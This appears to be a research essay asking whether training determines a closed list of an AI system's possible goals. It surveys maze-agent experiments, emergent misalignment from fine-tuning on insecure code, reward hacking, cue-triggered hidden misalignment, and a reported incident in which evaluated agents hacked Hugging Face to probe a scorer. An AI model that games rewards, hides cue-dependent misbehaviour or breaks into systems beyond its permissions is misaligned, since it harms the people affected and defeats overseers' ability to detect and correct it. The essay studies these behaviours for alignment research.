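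A strong preference for the simplest concept would also lead to odd predictions. Carlsmith supposes that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands physics. If simplicity alone decided the outcome, training a model to collect gold coins might produce a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, and suggests that concepts which mattered during training may be easier to turn into goals. That seems plausible and would help shorten the list, but it is a further claim about training that nobody has established.

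The reply also has to limit how features combine. Ten thousand features give 10,000 goals of the form "seek A", but nearly 100 million of the form "seek A unless B is present". The mouse that fetches cheese only in the top right corner has a goal of this second kind. Allowing a second exception gives about 500 billion. Goals can also weigh several features against one another, as the mouse's might weigh cheese against distance, and the possible weights form a continuous range.

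A list of 100 million goals would still be an achievement, and it would rest on the kind of weak premise that Norton recommended. If researchers could create situations that distinguish the goals, and each test ruled out half of those remaining, 27 tests would narrow the list to one.

The list of features must also be complete. If it omits a feature like the straight-line distance in Mini and colleagues' maze network, the list of goals will omit any goal based on that feature. Later training must not add features that could become goals, which is a strong assumption for a system that keeps learning after its release.

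Finally, the name researchers give a feature has to stay accurate in new situations. A feature that responds to cheese in every training maze might respond to anything yellow in a new one. In that case, "seek what this feature detects" could be the right entry on the list, but "seek cheese" would still wrongly describe what the mouse will do.

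## What experiments show about the goals that training produces

The best experimental evidence for a short list of possible goals comes from experiments with mazes. Brown and Young tried to predict what trained agents would pursue in unfamiliar situations, using only a description of their training. Their predictions were accurate enough to give some support, for one kind of agent, to premise 1, that training has a known inductive bias. Language models are harder to predict, largely because what they learn at one stage of training affects what they learn at the next.

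### Predicting preferences from a training history

Each agent saw a picture of an 8 × 8 maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Every agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on another goal for 3 million more. Some mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents altogether and counted 190 distinct training pipelines of one or two stages.

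They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one, if either, it reached first. The 24 objects combined four colours with six shapes, and each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs. The training reward did not require an agent to choose consistently between the objects.

The agents were fairly consistent all the same. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that

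P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Under this formula, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C more strongly than either. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. With near-ties left out, 89.73% of the predictions were right.

The next step was to predict these preferences from training, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents each agent by 10 numbers, w, in place of the 4.8 million weights in its network. A list of zeros and ones, φ, records an object's features, so a red cross has a 1 for "red" and a 1 for "cross". The object's value to the agent is

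v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that determines how readily agents come to value each feature and how training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent goes to a is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither object.

The method then simulates training on the 10 numbers, which start out equal and change step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term, with strength τ, favours some randomness, which keeps this probability below 1. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulation settles once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. A second training stage starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

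S has 55 adjustable entries. With τ and the common starting value, that makes 57 hyperparameters, which all 298 agents share.

With one object in the maze, every training step in this model moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in three. Since Sᵀφ is at right angles to this hyperplane, training takes w to the nearest point on it, an operation called projection. Gradient descent does the same in a linear model. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and training on that goal then projects w onto it.

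Suppose, for example, that S treats all features equally and separately, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a blue cross, it already has a value of 1 because it is blue, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between blue and cross.

| Training history | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
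|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then blue cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then blue diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After two stages of training, the earlier shape keeps its full value, the shared colour has gained value, and the later shape has only half the value it would have had alone. Brown and Young observed all of these effects in real agents. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this reduction to gradient starvation, where one feature blocks another.

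The model predicted the agents' choices far better than chance. Its average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for chance, which treats all three outcomes as equally likely. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gave a lower error of 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half the error of chance.

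### Why ten numbers do not make a closed list

A model like this could serve as a list of possible goals. Its 10 numbers can take any values, so it describes a continuous family of goals, much as physicists' parameters described a family of rivals to Einstein's theory of gravitation. Knowing an agent's training history narrows the family considerably. But an investigator would have to know that no agent's goal lies outside the family to treat it as complete.

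Brown and Young chose objects that differed only in colour and shape, so their experiment could not reveal preferences about any other feature. Each recorded preference is also an average over 100 mazes, so an agent that cared about straight-line distance, as Mini and colleagues' maze network did, could have produced the same averages as one that did not.

Even colour and shape did not combine as simply as the model assumes, because some preferences depended on particular combinations of the two. When Brown and Young fitted each agent's choices using a separate value for each feature, the error was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when they gave each object its own score. The model's predictions from training were even less accurate. When an agent reached one of the objects, it picked the preferred one in 79% of clear cases.

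The agents also came to value features that their training had never rewarded. No agent had a circle as its goal, but in the fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles by about a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds. Training on crosses lowers the value of rings. A list of only the features of the training goals would have omitted some of what the agents pursued.

Old goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. For premise 4, this means that a list of a system's possible goals has to cover the goals of every stage, including those no longer rewarded. The order of the stages mattered less overall. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153, almost the same as the full model's. However, reversing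 the order could significantly change an agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. They suggest that using many similar pipelines partly makes up for not repeating runs. But a single run of each pipeline cannot show how much its outcome varies, and outcomes varied widely among the 100 copies of BERT.

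### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Researchers cannot choose the features that a large language model learns. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to behave as a helpful assistant. They often also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers now use a surprising effect of fine-tuning to study how these stages interact.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

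The insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same answers did not produce it when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. The model could write insecure code when asked for programming help and otherwise behave as before, or it could behave badly in general. This resembles the choice between the cheese and the corner, except that the model has already been trained extensively. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two kinds of solution and argued that the general one is easier to learn.

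They found that the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm, and is more stable, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The smaller change fits the theorem about linear models, and the greater stability fits singular learning theory.

Soligo and colleagues still got a model to learn the narrow solution by adding a KL divergence penalty, which grew as the model's probabilities for the next piece of text moved further from the original model's. After a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment became general again. Training evidently favours the general solution strongly, but premise 2 requires training to rule out the narrow one.

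A defender of a closed list could reply that the penalty changes the training procedure, and that ordinary fine-tuning might still never reach the narrow solution. An experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but caused clearly less misalignment elsewhere. They found only small differences, which shrank as they tested the models on more questions.

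This result comes from one model and one data set, and a search that varies only the schedule could easily miss other ways of reaching the narrow solution. Kaczér and colleagues found one that doesn't change the loss function. They mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful training data, choosing ones that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. This largely prevented broad misalignment while still allowing the model to learn narrow misalignment. Their own KL penalty, calculated on the harmful training examples, suppressed both.

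Anyone who claims that ordinary fine-tuning excludes narrow misalignment would therefore have to specify the fine-tuning data precisely. Their list of possible goals would also still include "behaves badly in general", which could describe many different goals.

### One misaligned character or many

That description would be more useful if all these models had adopted the same character. Language models learn about many people and fictional characters from text, and one explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a malicious one. The list of possible goals might then be a list of characters the model already knows, much as goals are built from existing features in the learned-features reply.

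Several teams have found patterns inside models that support this explanation. Researchers can treat a pattern of internal activity as a direction in a space with many dimensions, then strengthen or remove it to see how the model's answers change. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had similar "misalignment directions". Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, were mostly above 0.8.

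Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the directions produced by different training data are not always similar. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. They then removed different directions from the model trained on bad medical advice.

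| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code model's direction more than tripled the misalignment. If both models had switched to the same character in the same way, removing either direction should have reduced it.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told original models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship.

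These correlations depend on another language model's scores for how harmful the answers were, and those scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. The reported results also come from the layer where the correlation was strongest, although it appeared in many layers. The evidence still counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply activates a single malicious character.

Seemingly minor features of the data also affect misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and coding examples as requests for advice, while keeping the content the same. These format changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across all their comparisons. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers equalised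 the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Premise 1 requires researchers to know the bias of training well enough to predict its effects. Training does tend to favour the general solution, but predicting a particular model's behaviour also requires knowing which details of the data will matter.

### When the same behaviour leads to different results

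Reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks were graded (reward hacking). The models also became misaligned in other ways.

The researchers could reduce the broader misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of 75% to 90%. Hacking could earn reward with or without this prompt, so the reward alone did not determine what the model would do in other situations.

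MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour during pretraining, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. If so, the result of reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining. To predict that result from inductive bias, researchers would need to know which behaviours the model associates with one another at the start of each training stage.

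Later safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. Someone who had run only the chat tests would have wrongly ruled out the misaligned behaviour.

Inoculation prompting may also teach models to show some unwanted traits only when something in the context triggers them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested the technique in supervised fine-tuning, suggests this possibility.

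### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers in models that seemed well behaved. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The table shows this result alongside results from three of their other experiments.

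| Model and fine-tuning data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | A similar teaching request | Near 0% | 7.1% |
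| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | A request to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The misbehaviour extended beyond the subject of the cue. With the coding cue, for example, models gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour both in general and in contexts that resemble the training data. Adding good examples can remove the general change but leave the context-specific change in place.

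A rare response can be hard to find even with the right cue. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, an investigator needs about 730 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the cue, a much larger sample might contain no misaligned answers.

The cues can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an added instruction, most of the models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler. They often did so when given the training instruction, and sometimes when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Only the random seed differed between these models,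 so a single training run could not have revealed this path dependence.

The effects may be weaker in full-scale training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, the original training instruction produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

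Most of these experiments also measured answers to short questions. A harmful answer shows how a model responds in that situation, but not what it would try to achieve over a long task. The results still bear directly on premise 4, because later training can make an earlier tendency disappear from standard tests without removing it, and the situation that reveals it may first arise in deployment.

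### A motive from a real incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an evaluation organisation, published its investigation of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

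This motive could belong under several entries in Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast*. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to get a high score, it belongs under "reward or reinforcement". If investigating graders had often helped in training, and the agents had come to do it for its own sake, it belongs under proxies, which already include knowledge. The agents might also have been following a distorted version of their instructions, or pursuing something that belongs under "other goals".

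METR inferred the motive from the agents' behaviour and transcripts, not from a theory of what their training could produce. The possible explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. An agent that cares only about its score should stop investigating the scorer when its work is no longer graded, but one that has come to value understanding scorers might continue.
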